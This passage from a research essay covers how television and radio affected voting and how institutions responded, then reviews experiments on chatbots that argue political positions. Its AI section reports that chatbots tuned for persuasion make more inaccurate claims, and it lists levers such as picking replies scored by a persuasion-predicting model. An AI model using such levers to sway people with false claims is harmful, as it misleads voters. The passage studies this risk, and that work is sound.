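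Bühler and Dickens (2024), in *From Couch to Poll*, found that turnout fell in districts with public television and did not measurably change in districts with private television. Newspaper circulation fell at similar rates in cities with either kind of station, and both kinds carried about the same share of entertainment, so the difference in turnout probably came from local news. According to 190researchblog's *National Content, Local Consequences*, which summarises the version published in 2026, public television lowered turnout by 2.1 percentage points. Members of Parliament from those districts also spoke less about local matters and voted with their party more often.

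The same summary reports that incumbents' electoral advantage grew by about 11% in districts with public television. The 2024 version found no such advantage, so this result is less secure. Although Bühler and Dickens adjust carefully for when television was likely to reach each district, the main finding also has a weakness because ownership of local stations was not random. The CBC started with Montreal and Toronto, and the government used private stations to serve areas that the CBC did not plan to cover.

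Together, these cases suggest that turnout falls when people lose local political news and television doesn't replace it:

| Television | Newspapers | Local news on television | Turnout |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, mainly commercial, from the 1940s | lost readers | little | fell, mostly in off-years |
| Norway, public, from 1960 | kept subscribers | little | rose slightly |
| Canada, public, 1950s | lost readers | some | fell |
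| Canada, private, 1950s | lost readers | about twice as much as on public stations | no clear change |

This explanation was worked out after the results were known, and four cases are too few to rule out alternatives. But unlike ownership alone, it explains why public television raised turnout in Norway and lowered it in Canada. Canada's public broadcaster had a duty to inform the nation, but its coverage did not make up for the local news that Canadians stopped reading.

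### Do public broadcasters leave their viewers better informed?

Turnout is only one measure of political health, and a public broadcaster could improve what people know without raising it. *Auntie Knows Best?* (Soroka, Andrew and colleagues, 2012) reports on 2010 surveys of people in Canada, Italy, Japan, Norway, South Korea and the United Kingdom. People who watched public news knew more about domestic and international affairs than people who watched commercial news for the same amount of time. Their knowledge of sport and entertainment did not clearly differ.

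People who already follow politics may prefer public news, so Soroka and colleagues matched its viewers with similar people who did not watch it. Matching can account only for characteristics that the survey recorded, and they acknowledge that it does not fully solve the problem. Panel studies, which interview the same people repeatedly, are better at separating what viewers learn from what they already knew. A Norwegian panel study that they cite found no evidence that public news was more informative than commercial news.

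The advantage of public news also varied across the six countries, and in some it was absent. It was largest where the public broadcaster had a big audience, got most of its money from public funds and had strong legal independence from the government. Six countries are too few to tell which of these conditions matters most. An earlier study covering 35 cases, which Soroka and colleagues also discuss, found benefits only among people who knew least to begin with. We would expect this if public broadcasting works by showing news to people who were not looking for it.

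### Berlusconi's entertainment channels

Italy shows that television with no political content can affect votes years later. Private broadcasters could not operate nationally, but in the early 1980s the businessman Silvio Berlusconi built a network, later called Mediaset, by buying local stations and showing the same programmes on all of them. It showed soap operas, action series, cartoons and quiz shows, and carried no news until 1991. Its signal reached about half of Italians in 1985 and nearly all of them by 1990. Berlusconi did not decide to enter politics until 1993.

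*The Political Legacy of Entertainment TV* (Durante, Pinotti and Tesei, 2019) found that people with early access to these channels were more likely to vote for Berlusconi's party, Forza Italia, in 1994 and in the next four elections. The researchers used the same terrain method as Wang's study of Father Coughlin, but compared only places within the same small area. Places with a better signal were still slightly richer and better educated, so the researchers adjusted for both. An earlier version of the paper (Durante, Pinotti and Tesei, 2017) estimated that a signal one standard deviation stronger in 1985 raised the party's share of the vote by 0.85 percentage points in 1994 and 1.0 point in 2008. Early signal strength was unrelated to how places voted between 1976 and 1992.

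The effect on Forza Italia had disappeared by 2013, but that year the Five Star Movement won an extra half a point in the same places. This new party, led by the former comedian Beppe Grillo, had a different ideology but a similar populist style. Early viewers had apparently become more open to populists in general, not only to Silvio Berlusconi, who owned the channels.

Almost all the effect came from two age groups. A stronger early signal raised support for Forza Italia by 7.8 points among people who were under ten in 1985 and by 9.8 points among those who were 55 or older. Durante and colleagues note that these groups included the most heavy viewers. But people aged 10 to 24 watched about as much television as the over-55s and showed no clear effect, so the amount of viewing can't fully explain the difference.

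Ordinary partisan news probably explains the effect on the older group. Those with early access were 16.6 percentage points more likely to get their news mainly from Mediaset after 1991, and its bulletins favoured Berlusconi. These viewers had become loyal to the channels years earlier, before the channels carried any political content.

For children, entertainment television may have displaced reading and activities with other people, leaving them less able to judge a political argument and less interested in politics as adults. Durante and colleagues tested this with a 2012 international assessment of adult skills. Where the early signal was one standard deviation stronger, people who had been under ten in 1985 scored about a quarter of a standard deviation lower in numeracy and about a fifth of a standard deviation lower in literacy. In election surveys, the same age group was 13 points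 less likely to be interested in politics and 10 points less likely to belong to a voluntary association. Consistent with this explanation, the parties that gained most from early exposure were those that did worst among educated and civically active voters.

The evidence for this route is weaker than the evidence on votes. The margin of error on the numeracy result is almost as large as the result itself, and the literacy result is not statistically significant at the usual level. The surveys also recorded where people lived as adults, and some had presumably grown up elsewhere. But research from Norway supports the first step. Hernæs, Markussen and Røed (2019), in *Television, Cognitive Ability, and High School Completion*, found that growing up with more commercial cable television lowered boys' cognitive ability and made them less likely to finish secondary school. They too attribute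 this to light entertainment replacing more stimulating activities.

Unlike television in the United States, early access to Mediaset did not lower turnout. A vote for Forza Italia or the Five Star Movement is not a harm in itself, but a generation that knows less and takes less part in public life would be a lasting loss. If the findings about children are right, that loss was still visible nearly thirty years later.

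### What people expected of television

Between 1946 and the early 1950s, turnout in the United States fell in places with television relative to places still waiting for it. American broadcasters expected television to educate voters, and in 1960 Sig Mickelson of CBS still foresaw an "infinite broadening of the democratic process". Governments that worried about television mostly worried about its messages. Italy's Constitutional Court upheld the ban on private television in 1960 because it held that the state would better protect impartiality. That did not address the risk from channels that carried no news. Canada built up the CBC to keep American culture from overwhelming its own, and turnout fell in the districts that received the CBC's national programmes with little local news.

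The Norwegian opponents of television came closest to predicting these effects, because they feared that commercial programmes would dull their audience. Elsewhere, people who examined broadcasts for bias or propaganda would have found little wrong with a quiz show. Researchers could make the same mistake with chatbots if they measure only how well chatbots persuade, and not what people stop reading to use them.

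## How long institutions took to adapt, and at what cost

Democracies have lived through the arrival of print, radio and television, and some people conclude that they will cope with AI persuasion too. How reassuring that history is depends on how long institutions took to respond, whether their responses worked, and what other effects those responses had.

To allow comparison, the delay in each case is measured from when the medium came into mass use to the first response that plausibly limited the harm. For radio and television, mass use means that about a quarter of households had a set. For print, the starting points are rougher, namely Luther's pamphlets in Europe and the cheap daily papers of the 1830s in the United States.

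| Medium | Mass use | Harm | First response that plausibly limited it | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Print in Europe | about 1520 | religious war and persecution | Peace of Augsburg, 1555 | about 35 |
| American newspapers | 1830s | party papers hid damaging news from their readers | growth of independent city papers, by 1880 | about 45 |
| American radio | about 1928 | Coughlin's attacks on Jews and support for dictatorship | broadcasters' code, 1939 | about 11 |
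| German radio | about 1933 | propaganda for a dictatorship | independent public broadcasters, 1948 | about 15 |
| American television | about 1951 | less local political information, lower turnout | none clear; longer network news from 1963 | at least 12 |

### How much the dates matter

The Peace of Augsburg let each German prince choose between Catholicism and Lutheranism, and it kept the Holy Roman Empire out of general religious war for about sixty years. But it did not deal with printing, and the Thirty Years' War followed. Measured from Gutenberg's first press to the end of that war in 1648, adaptation took almost 200 years instead of 35.

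American newspapers took anywhere from almost no time to nearly a century and a half to adapt, depending on what counts as adapting. The *New York Herald* promised to support no party when it opened in 1835, so independence from parties arguably arrived with the cheap press. But party papers still dominated the big cities in 1870, and newspaper coverage was still becoming less partisan well into the twentieth century.

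Congress passed a radio law in 1927, slightly before radio met the test for mass use. It required any station that gave airtime to one candidate to offer the same opportunity to the others. If that law counts as the first response, American institutions adapted in advance. If the delay is measured instead from Father Coughlin's defence of Nazi violence in November 1938, the industry acted within a year, and he was off the air in less than two years.

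Weimar Germany responded early by keeping the Nazis off the radio, but this stopped working when Hitler became chancellor. The fifteen years in the table run from then until foreign armies imposed a new system.

It is harder to say how long institutions took to adapt to television than to print or radio, because they may never have responded effectively. Half-hour network news and, from 1967, federal money for public broadcasting may have informed some viewers about national politics. But neither replaced the local news that people had stopped reading, and turnout in off-year elections kept falling.

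Institutions adapted to broadcasting sooner than to print, but five cases with dates that could be set differently can't show that institutions have become faster. Television, the newest medium in the table, has the least convincing institutional response, and it also spread fastest. Americans owned fewer than 10,000 television sets in 1945 and 46 million by 1960, according to The Conversation.

### Censorship of the press and its end

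Governments usually responded to print by trying to control who could publish. Emperor Charles V banned Luther's writings in 1521, and the Pope issued an index of forbidden books in 1559. In England, the Crown gave the Stationers' Company, the London guild of printers and booksellers, a near monopoly on printing in 1557, and in return the guild searched for illegal presses. Later laws also required an official to approve each text before printing.

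None of this counts as adaptation in the sense used here, because silencing a government's critics itself harms democratic politics. Parliament did not let the English licensing law lapse until 1695, almost 140 years after the Stationers got their monopoly. The House of Commons gave mainly practical reasons, such as the monopoly's cost to the book trade and the intrusive searches, and said little about free expression as a principle.

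Newspapers multiplied after 1695, but controls on the press lasted much longer than the emergencies that had led to them. Governments could still prosecute publishers for seditious libel. From 1712 Parliament also taxed newspapers, which made them too expensive for many poorer readers, and it did not abolish the last of the stamp duty until 1855.

### Licensing American radio

Two radio stations on the same frequency interfere with each other, so somebody has to decide who may broadcast. In the United States, the Commerce Department did this until 1926, when a court ruled that it had no power to assign frequencies. Stations then began moving to whichever frequencies they liked. The Radio Act of 1927 created the Federal Radio Commission, which issued licences to stations that served the "public interest, convenience, or necessity". The Communications Act of 1934 transferred the commission's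 powers to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). Both laws forbade the regulator to censor programmes, but it could refuse to renew a station's licence.

The commission's technical decisions also determined who could broadcast. In the mid-1920s, universities, churches and civic groups ran about a third of radio stations. *Today's Media Landscape Took Root a Century Ago* (Schulman, 2023) describes how regulators favoured applicants with the best equipment. They gave nearly all the licences to commercial stations that belonged, or would soon belong, to the NBC and CBS networks. The 1927 Act solved the problem of interference in a way that helped create the concentrated industry that later reformers tried to break up.

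The FCC had some success against the networks. It ordered NBC to sell one of its two networks, which became ABC, and the Supreme Court upheld the FCC's network rules in 1943. In January 1941 the FCC had also adopted the Mayflower doctrine, which barred stations from taking an editorial position on public controversies. John (2025) argues that without this rule, American radio would probably have been much more divided over the Second World War.

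That may have been good for national unity, but it also suited the government. John notes that President Roosevelt expected fairer treatment from broadcasters than from newspapers because a federal agency controlled the broadcasters' licences. A rule against editorials spared him criticism from station owners during a bitter argument over whether to enter the war.

### How Father Coughlin left the air

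On 20 November 1938, less than two weeks after the Nazis' nationwide attack on Jews, Coughlin defended the violence on the air. A few New York stations cancelled his programme and others demanded his scripts in advance, according to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Father Coughlin Blames Jews for Nazi Violence*. But he could still buy time on other stations.

The industry as a whole responded the following July, when the National Association of Broadcasters (1939) adopted a code. It banned attacks on anyone's race or religion. It also required stations to provide free time for controversial issues, divide that time fairly and not sell any. The main reason given for the ban on sales was that selling time would give a powerful public forum to whoever had the most money. The ban did not apply to election broadcasts, or to sponsored debates if the station kept control of their fairness.

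In October 1939 the association's code committee confirmed that the ban covered speakers like Coughlin. Variety (1939) reported that the committee cut a mention of the individuals affected from the first draft of its statement to avoid accusations of discrimination. The code exempted contracts that stations had already signed, and most of Coughlin's ran into 1940. The Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Air Code Gives Coughlin Difficulty in Finding Outlets for Radio Talks* (1940) reported that no New York station would take him when he tried to arrange a new season that summer. On 23 September he announced that he had been forced off the air.

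Accounts differ on who forced Coughlin off the air. The Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *N.A.B. Hails Barring of Coughlin by Radio Stations* reports that the broadcasters' association called the barring "a real milestone in self regulation" and said it had not contacted any station about him, apart from a committee statement on whether his planned talks counted as political broadcasts. But the museum writes that stations risked losing their licences if they did not comply, and only the FCC could revoke a licence. The two accounts are compatible if stations followed the code partly because they feared the regulator, but in that case the change was less voluntary than the association claimed.

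The code also divided supporters of free speech. The Detroit station WJR, where Coughlin's broadcasts originated, complained that the code violated freedom of speech, while the American Civil Liberties Union defended it. WJR's position was weak because the station had recently refused to let a Unitarian minister reply to Coughlin, according to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Civil Liberties Union Defends Radio Code*.

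The ban on selling time affected not only Coughlin but also trade unions that wanted to buy airtime. In 1945, after a union complained about an Ohio station, the FCC said that a blanket refusal to sell time for controversial issues was against the public interest. Enforcement was also uneven. The American Historical Association's *How Far Should the Government Control Radio?* (1946) pointed out that regular news commentators appeared on paid time and often took sides.

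Taking Coughlin off the air probably limited the harm, since he still had several million regular listeners in the late 1930s. But his audience had already shrunk as he became more extreme, and his effect on votes outlasted his broadcasts. His newspaper, *Social Justice*, continued until 1942, when the government barred it from the mail and his archbishop threatened to remove him from the priesthood, according to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *The Radio Priest*. Stopping one man took action by the broadcasting industry, the federal government and the Catholic Church, and the last steps came after the United States had gone to war with Germany.

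### What remained of the reforms of the 1940s

Coughlin's removal did not change the structure of American radio, which many reformers thought was the real problem. An essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute describes their two main efforts. In 1946 an FCC report known as the Blue Book proposed requiring stations to broadcast non-profit and public affairs programmes and limit their advertising in order to keep their licences. The Hutchins Commission, a panel of scholars funded mainly by the magazine publisher Henry Luce, considered whether the media giants "should be slain or persuaded to be good", as one member put it, and in 1947 decided on persuasion.

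Broadcasters attacked the Blue Book as un-American, and the FCC never seriously enforced it. The Hutchins Commission influenced journalists' ethics more than the law. The Knight essay blames corporate power for this failure, and the industry's campaign was fierce. But the Blue Book would have let political appointees judge programme content, and the next twenty years showed why that was a reasonable worry.

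The main reform to survive was the Fairness Doctrine of 1949. It let stations broadcast editorials again but required them to cover important public issues and to include opposing views in that coverage. These issues went well beyond elections, to subjects such as the building of nuclear plants and workers' rights (Ruane, 2011, *Fairness Doctrine*).

### Fairness rules as a weapon

In 1964 the evangelist Billy James Hargis used part of a radio programme to link the journalist Fred Cook to communism. Cook had written a hostile book about Barry Goldwater, the Republican presidential candidate. Cook asked WGCB, a small station in Red Lion, Pennsylvania, for free time to reply, and it refused. The FCC sided with Cook, and in 1969 the Supreme Court unanimously upheld its decision.

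The principle seems fair, but following it was expensive for stations. *From the Dial to the Aisle* (Pienkny, 2025) explains that a station broadcasting three hours of partisan talk might have to give as much time to the other side, which could be far less popular. Anyone who felt attacked could also ask for free time. Most stations avoided the problem by playing music, and the few talk hosts mostly kept their political views to themselves, so listeners often heard neither side of an argument, though the rule was meant to give them both.

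Hargis was one of several conservative hosts who nevertheless built large audiences by buying time on small stations. Another, Carl McIntire, was on more than 400 stations by 1964, according to a Cato Institute summary by the historian Paul Matzko. *Conservative Talk Radio and political persuasion in the US, 1950–1970* (Engist, Matzko and Merkus, 2024) found that the Republican vote rose in counties where local stations added these programmes. Matzko puts the rise at 3% within two congressional elections. The researchers found little sign of a shift beforehand, which makes it less likely that stations chose the programmes because their listeners were already becoming more conservative.

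Officials in the Kennedy administration wanted to stop these broadcasters. Bill Ruder, then an assistant secretary of commerce, later admitted that their strategy was to use the Fairness Doctrine to "challenge and harass right-wing broadcasters" until they found it too expensive to continue (quoted in Gattuso 2007, *Back to Muzak?*). In 1970 the FCC refused to renew the licence of WXUR, a Pennsylvania station that McIntire's seminary owned.

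Matzko calls this a censorship campaign, and Law & Liberty's *Talk Radio, Take One* goes further, claiming the government made conservative radio "effectively illegal". That is an exaggeration, because a station could still carry these hosts if it was willing to give opponents airtime. Both publications favour less regulation, but Ruder had no obvious reason to invent a story that made his own side look bad. Republicans saw the same opportunity, and in 1972 President Nixon predicted "damnable" problems for the *Washington Post* over its Watergate coverage, because the paper's owner needed the government to renew its television licences.

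American officials who already controlled broadcasting could use that power against their opponents, whereas Weimar Germany's controls did harm only after someone else took them over. But American broadcasters could go to court, and rival parties could win the next election and appoint new regulators.

### What happened after the Fairness Doctrine

The FCC repealed the Fairness Doctrine in August 1987. Congress had voted to write it into law that June, but President Reagan vetoed the bill. A year later, Rush Limbaugh's conservative talk show went into national syndication, and by 1993 it was on 610 stations. In the ten years after the repeal, the number of talk stations grew from 127 to 633.

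Because the repeal applied to the whole country at once, Pienkny measured its effect by comparing votes, before and after it, in counties where talk radio was likely to grow by different amounts. Talk radio grew most in markets that had little of it in 1980, where new programmes faced few rivals, so Pienkny used each market's 1980 share of talk radio to predict its later growth. Until 1987, votes in counties with high and low predicted growth had followed similar trends. From 1992 onwards, the Republican share of the presidential vote in the quarter of counties with the most predicted growth was about four points higher, relative to the quarter with the least, than it had been before the repeal. Turnout did not clearly change. Predicted growth in three other popular radio formats had no similar effect on votes.

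These results are better evidence about talk radio than about the Fairness Doctrine. In the 1980s satellites made it much cheaper to send a national programme to small stations, so talk radio might have grown even under the old rules. The timing suggests the repeal mattered, since talk radio's audience was flat for the five years before the repeal and rose immediately afterwards. But the study can't separate the effect of the repeal from the effect of cheaper satellite distribution.

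Salem Communications, a Christian radio company, expanded during the same period. It owned 18 stations in the mainland United States in 1992, 34 in 1996 and 93 in 2004. In 1995 it began to combine religious teaching with conservative political talk. A year later, the Telecommunications Act abolished the national limit of 40 radio stations per company.

McRae (2025), in *From the Pulpit to the Polls*, measured Salem's effect with the terrain method Wang used for Coughlin. Between 1992 and 1996, a signal one standard deviation stronger raised the Republican share of the presidential vote by 0.8 percentage points. In the quarter of counties with the most evangelical Protestants, the effect was about 1.25 points. McRae calculated a persuasion rate of about 3%, far below Coughlin's 28%. Two other evangelical networks that paid less attention to elections had no clear effect on votes, which suggests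 that Salem's political programmes were responsible.

One of McRae's own checks gives some reason to doubt the main result. Between 1980 and 1984, long before the expansion, places that would later gain a stronger Salem signal moved towards the Republicans by 0.65 points per standard deviation. That estimate is nearly as large as the main result, although it is imprecise and the checks on the next two elections show no consistent pattern. The average effect also faded to 0.4 points when measured from 1992 to 2004 and was no longer statistically significant, although in strongly evangelical counties it had grown to about 1.6 points.

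The 1996 Act can't explain the first result, because Salem was still below the old limit of 40 stations that year. The repeal of the Fairness Doctrine is a more likely cause, since it let Salem broadcast partisan talk without offering time to opponents. The later growth did depend on the Act. Salem also earned much of its money by selling airtime to religious programme makers. This protected it from advertisers' complaints, so it faced much less of the commercial pressure that had pushed American newspapers towards independence.

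### Public broadcasters and the German exception

Other democracies tried to avoid both private owners and direct government control. In 1927 Britain made the BBC a public corporation funded by a licence fee on radio sets. Like the American law of the same year, the change came before most people had a radio, and it was a response more to worries about interference and money than to any political harm radio had already done.

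Public ownership did not guarantee that opponents of the government could speak. During the General Strike of 1926, when the BBC was still a private company under a government licence, its manager John Reith persuaded ministers not to take it over, but he also kept the Labour leader, Ramsay MacDonald, off the air. The BBC preserved its independence partly by choosing not to defy the government when the government cared most. In Norway, where the introduction of public television was followed by a modest rise in voter turnout, the broadcaster faced no comparable crisis in the years researchers studied.

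West Germany built stronger protections in direct response to what had gone wrong. After 1945 the Allied armies controlled every transmitter. Many German politicians expected to get them back, but the British and Americans refused to restore state radio. In the British zone, Hugh Carleton Greene, a BBC journalist, helped set up an independent broadcaster that began work under its own charter in 1948. Similar laws for regional stations in the American zone followed in 1948 and 1949.

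The new system divided power over broadcasting. Each broadcaster was a public corporation that belonged to no ministry, and listeners paid for it through a fee. A council supervised it, with members from groups such as political parties, churches, trade unions and employers. The regional states were responsible for broadcasting, so no national government could take over every station at once, as Hitler's had.

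Chancellor Konrad Adenauer tested these protections by founding a national television company under federal control. In 1961 the Constitutional Court stopped it, ruling that broadcasting belonged to the states and that no government could control a broadcaster. The parties still gained influence through the councils. In 2014 the court ordered that politicians and state representatives hold no more than a third of the council seats at ZDF, a national television broadcaster.

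This is the most thorough response in the table, but it does not show a democracy adapting to a media shock, because Weimar Germany collapsed before it could correct its mistake. Its successor got a better system only after a dictatorship, the Holocaust and a world war, and only because an occupying power could overrule the politicians who wanted to restore the old one.

### Do democracies adapt?

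Some democracies have adapted to new media, but the record doesn't show that democracies in general can be relied on to do so. One reason is survivorship bias, the error of judging a whole group by the members that lasted. If ten democracies got radio, five collapsed and the other five passed good broadcasting laws, a historian who studied only the surviving five would find that all of them adapted, even though only half of the original ten did.

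About half of the European countries that were parliamentary democracies in 1920 were dictatorships by 1938. Most histories of successful media regulation are about the United States, Britain and Scandinavia, which stayed democratic, so relying on them alone would be misleading. But not every collapse was a failure to adapt to radio. Democracy ended in Italy, Poland and Portugal in the 1920s, before most people there could listen to a radio.

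It is also hard to know whether rules saved the surviving democracies, because a national law usually leaves no unexposed group to compare with. The German evidence from 1930 is probably the best sign that a restriction on extremists worked, but the effect of keeping the Nazis off the radio can't be separated from the effect of the government's own broadcasts.

Finally, the most dramatic media shocks coincided with economic depression and war. Coughlin's following grew during the Depression, and he lost listeners as the economy recovered and Americans grew more hostile to Nazi Germany. The Nazi vote rose with unemployment as well as with the spread of radio. West Germany's new broadcasters started work just before a long economic boom, while Allied troops were stationed in the country. Democracy might still have lasted in West Germany and failed in Weimar Germany if West Germany's broadcasting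 system had been worse and Weimar's better.

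## How persuasive a chatbot is once a political conversation begins

Radio and television sent everyone in the audience the same words. Someone who disagreed with Father Coughlin could turn the radio off, but could not make him answer an objection. A chatbot replies to whatever a person has just typed and can back up its reply with a page of facts and figures in about a second. Canvassers have always been able to answer objections on the doorstep, but not with that much evidence or at that speed.

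Most experiments so far test overt persuasion, in which the chatbot openly argues for a position. Researchers typically pay participants to rate their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100. They randomly assign some participants to talk with a chatbot that argues for the statement, then ask everyone to rate their agreement again. The effect is the difference in average agreement between those who talked with this chatbot and a control group that had no such conversation.

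### Conversation compared with a written message

The largest of these studies is *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), in which 76,977 adults in the UK discussed 707 political issues with 19 AI models. For comparison, some people only read a 200-word argument. Conversations moved opinions about 50% more than written arguments did. An argument written by OpenAI's GPT-4o moved opinions by 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model moved them by 2.9 points more. For the larger GPT-4.5, the argument moved opinions by 6.9 points and the conversation by a further 3.6.

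A smaller American study, *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025), had found that neither interaction nor tailoring to the individual was clearly more persuasive than a generic message. In the British study, the conversations lasted nine minutes on average, so people received more argument as well as answers to their own objections, and either could explain the extra three points.

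### What makes one model more persuasive than another

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues varied the chatbots' size, measured by the computing power used to train them, and their post-training, the further training that shapes how a model behaves. They also varied the chatbot's instructions and whether it had information about the person it was talking to, such as their age, party and reasons for their opinion.

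| Lever | Gain in persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in training | 1.6 |
| OpenAI's newer post-training of GPT-4o, compared with an older version of the same size | 3.5 |
| Choosing the reply likely to persuade most, open models | 2.3 |
| Choosing the reply likely to persuade most, commercial models | 0.6 |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence, compared with "be as persuasive as you can" | 2.3 |
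| Information about the person | 0.4 |

The researchers trained a second model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. Each time, the chatbot drafted at least a dozen replies and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This made a small open model, which anyone can download, at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A group that wants a persuasive chatbot therefore doesn't need the largest model or its developer's permission.

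Personalisation mattered much less than many people had feared. Moral appeals tailored to the listener's values, and a technique canvassers use to draw out people's own experiences, did worse than the basic instruction. The number of factual claims in the conversation predicted persuasion much better. When the instructions were compared, each additional claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points, and the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasion across all the experimental conditions.

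But telling a model to use facts does not always make it more persuasive. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested the same instruction on four newer models and found no overall benefit. The instruction reduced GPT-4.1's persuasive effect from 17.1 to 12.7 percentage points. Newer models may already use facts without being told to, but that would not explain why the instruction made GPT-4.1 less persuasive.

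### The cost in accuracy

In the British experiments, 81% of the claims were accurate, according to an automated fact-checker whose ratings closely matched those of professionals. The changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. A chatbot made as persuasive as possible would move opinions by an estimated 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points among people who had disagreed at the start, but about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

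The false claims seem to be a by-product of making so many claims. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. David Rand, one of the senior researchers, suggests in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that a model told to keep producing facts eventually runs out of good ones. This is only mildly reassuring, because the people a chatbot persuades may also end up misinformed.

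### Shifting opinions of presidential candidates

Rand also worked on a study of elections in three countries, published by Lin and colleagues in Nature in 2025. About two months before the 2024 American election, more than 2,300 people exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. They knew it would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025). Waldron (2026), in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, reports that the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, about four times the effect of advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020. The pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards Trump.

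The effects were much larger before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, where chatbots moved opposing voters by about 10 points. Conversations about a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs moved opinions by 10 to 14 points, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs*. Americans had probably made up their minds about Trump long before, whereas few people in Massachusetts probably had firm views on psychedelics. Television also had larger effects where party loyalty gave voters little guidance, as with Russia's new government party and the Republican primaries of 2010.

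Facts mattered in these experiments too, since the chatbots became far less persuasive when the researchers stopped them from using any. In all three countries, the chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims, even though the researchers had told them all to stick to the facts.

Most people who warmed to the other candidate still planned to vote as before. About one person in 25 in the United States and about one in ten in Canada and Poland reported a change in voting intention, according to Rand's figures, quoted in News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find*.

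### Chatbots against skilled human persuaders

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested whether a chatbot is more persuasive than a person. They ran four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to be persuaded. A website randomly matched each person with a human or AI persuader without revealing which. In the first three experiments, each pair exchanged typed messages about one of ten British policy questions for a median of 14 minutes. The control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

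The human persuaders ranged from ordinary survey participants to international debating champions:

| Human persuaders | Preparation | Opinion change they produced, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | none | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants | three hours of tournament conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | a week's notice of the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 |
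| 56 elite debaters | choice of issues, eight paid hours of research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | eight further hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Everyone except the ordinary participants competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Four of the debaters had been world champions. In the coaching sessions, the debaters could practise against the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, see what it would have written at any point, and see how far each of their conversations had moved the other person. Afterwards they made 54% more factual claims per conversation, but the improvement in their results was too small to distinguish from chance. The researchers estimated a separate effect for every human persuader in the first two experiments, and none beat the AI average.

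### Why the AI won

The debaters' messages averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds to arrive, while the AI's averaged 294 words and arrived in less than a second. In the second experiment, the researchers therefore limited one group of AI persuaders to roughly the debaters' message length and speed. In that group, the AI's advantage over the coached debaters disappeared, with an estimated difference of zero and a margin of error of less than two points either way.

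The restriction also cut the number of factual claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. People rated the restricted AI's arguments as weaker and said they had learned less from it. Their ratings of how well it understood them fell by about half as much. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasion. After adjusting for the number of claims, humans and AI did not clearly differ in persuasiveness.

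This is good evidence that the AI was more persuasive because it supplied more information, rather than because of charm or psychological insight. It doesn't show why more information persuades people. Each claim might add a little, a longer list might be more likely to include the argument that matters to a particular person, or people might take a long list as a sign of a strong case. The restriction also changed the length and timing of messages, so the experiment can't fully separate their effects from that of the number of claims.

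Typing also put the humans at a disadvantage. A canvasser can say far more in a quarter of an hour than they can type, so the AI's lead might be smaller face to face. But even at human speed, the AI did as well as the best group of people in the study. People were also poor at spotting its mistakes. Their sense that a persuader had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the persuader's claims that were false.

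### From opinions to actions

People can agree with a statement without acting on it, so researchers have also tested whether chatbots can get people to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked UK participants to sign real petitions with their name and email address, on subjects such as electoral reform and child poverty. A conversation with a chatbot that argued for the petition raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 points in the second.

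Different chatbots did best at changing opinions and at collecting signatures. Supplying facts about the issue was among the best of eight strategies for changing opinions but the worst for collecting signatures, adding 16.2 points. A chatbot free to combine all the strategies added 23.7. Changes of opinion came mainly from people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did. The volume of information therefore explains changes of opinion much better than it explains action. American newspapers also did more to mobilise people than to change their minds.

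In the last experiment with expert persuaders, the researchers gave people a £1 bonus, part of which they could donate to Save the Children, and recruited 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. People who talked to a canvasser gave about 7 pence more than the control group. Those who talked to an AI gave 21 pence more than the control group, an increase over three times as large. In this experiment the AI did use facts, about what a donation would achieve. But signing a petition or giving away part of a £1 bonus is easy, and neither result shows that a chatbot could get someone to switch parties or turn out to vote.

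### How long the effects last

A month after the British experiments on levers of persuasion, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's persuasive effect remained. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that about a third of the effect on Americans' opinions of Harris and Trump also lasted a month.

The longest follow-up comes from the study of expert persuaders. In September 2026, 2,782 people from the first three experiments answered the same policy questions again, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which could be due to chance. People who had talked to an AI about Save the Children were no longer clearly more generous to the charity. Still, 1.9 points is a large effect to remain months after a single 15-minute conversation, and it suggests that people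 had not simply given the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

The evidence on durability has other gaps. The petition study measured signatures only at the end of the conversation, and none of these experiments recorded how anyone voted. They also provide little evidence about the effect of repeated conversations. Fox News seems to have built its influence through small effects renewed daily, and frequent conversations with a chatbot might do the same. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) reports a field experiment that ran long enough to look for this, but it tested hidden persuasion rather than open argument.

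### Why these are not persuasion rates

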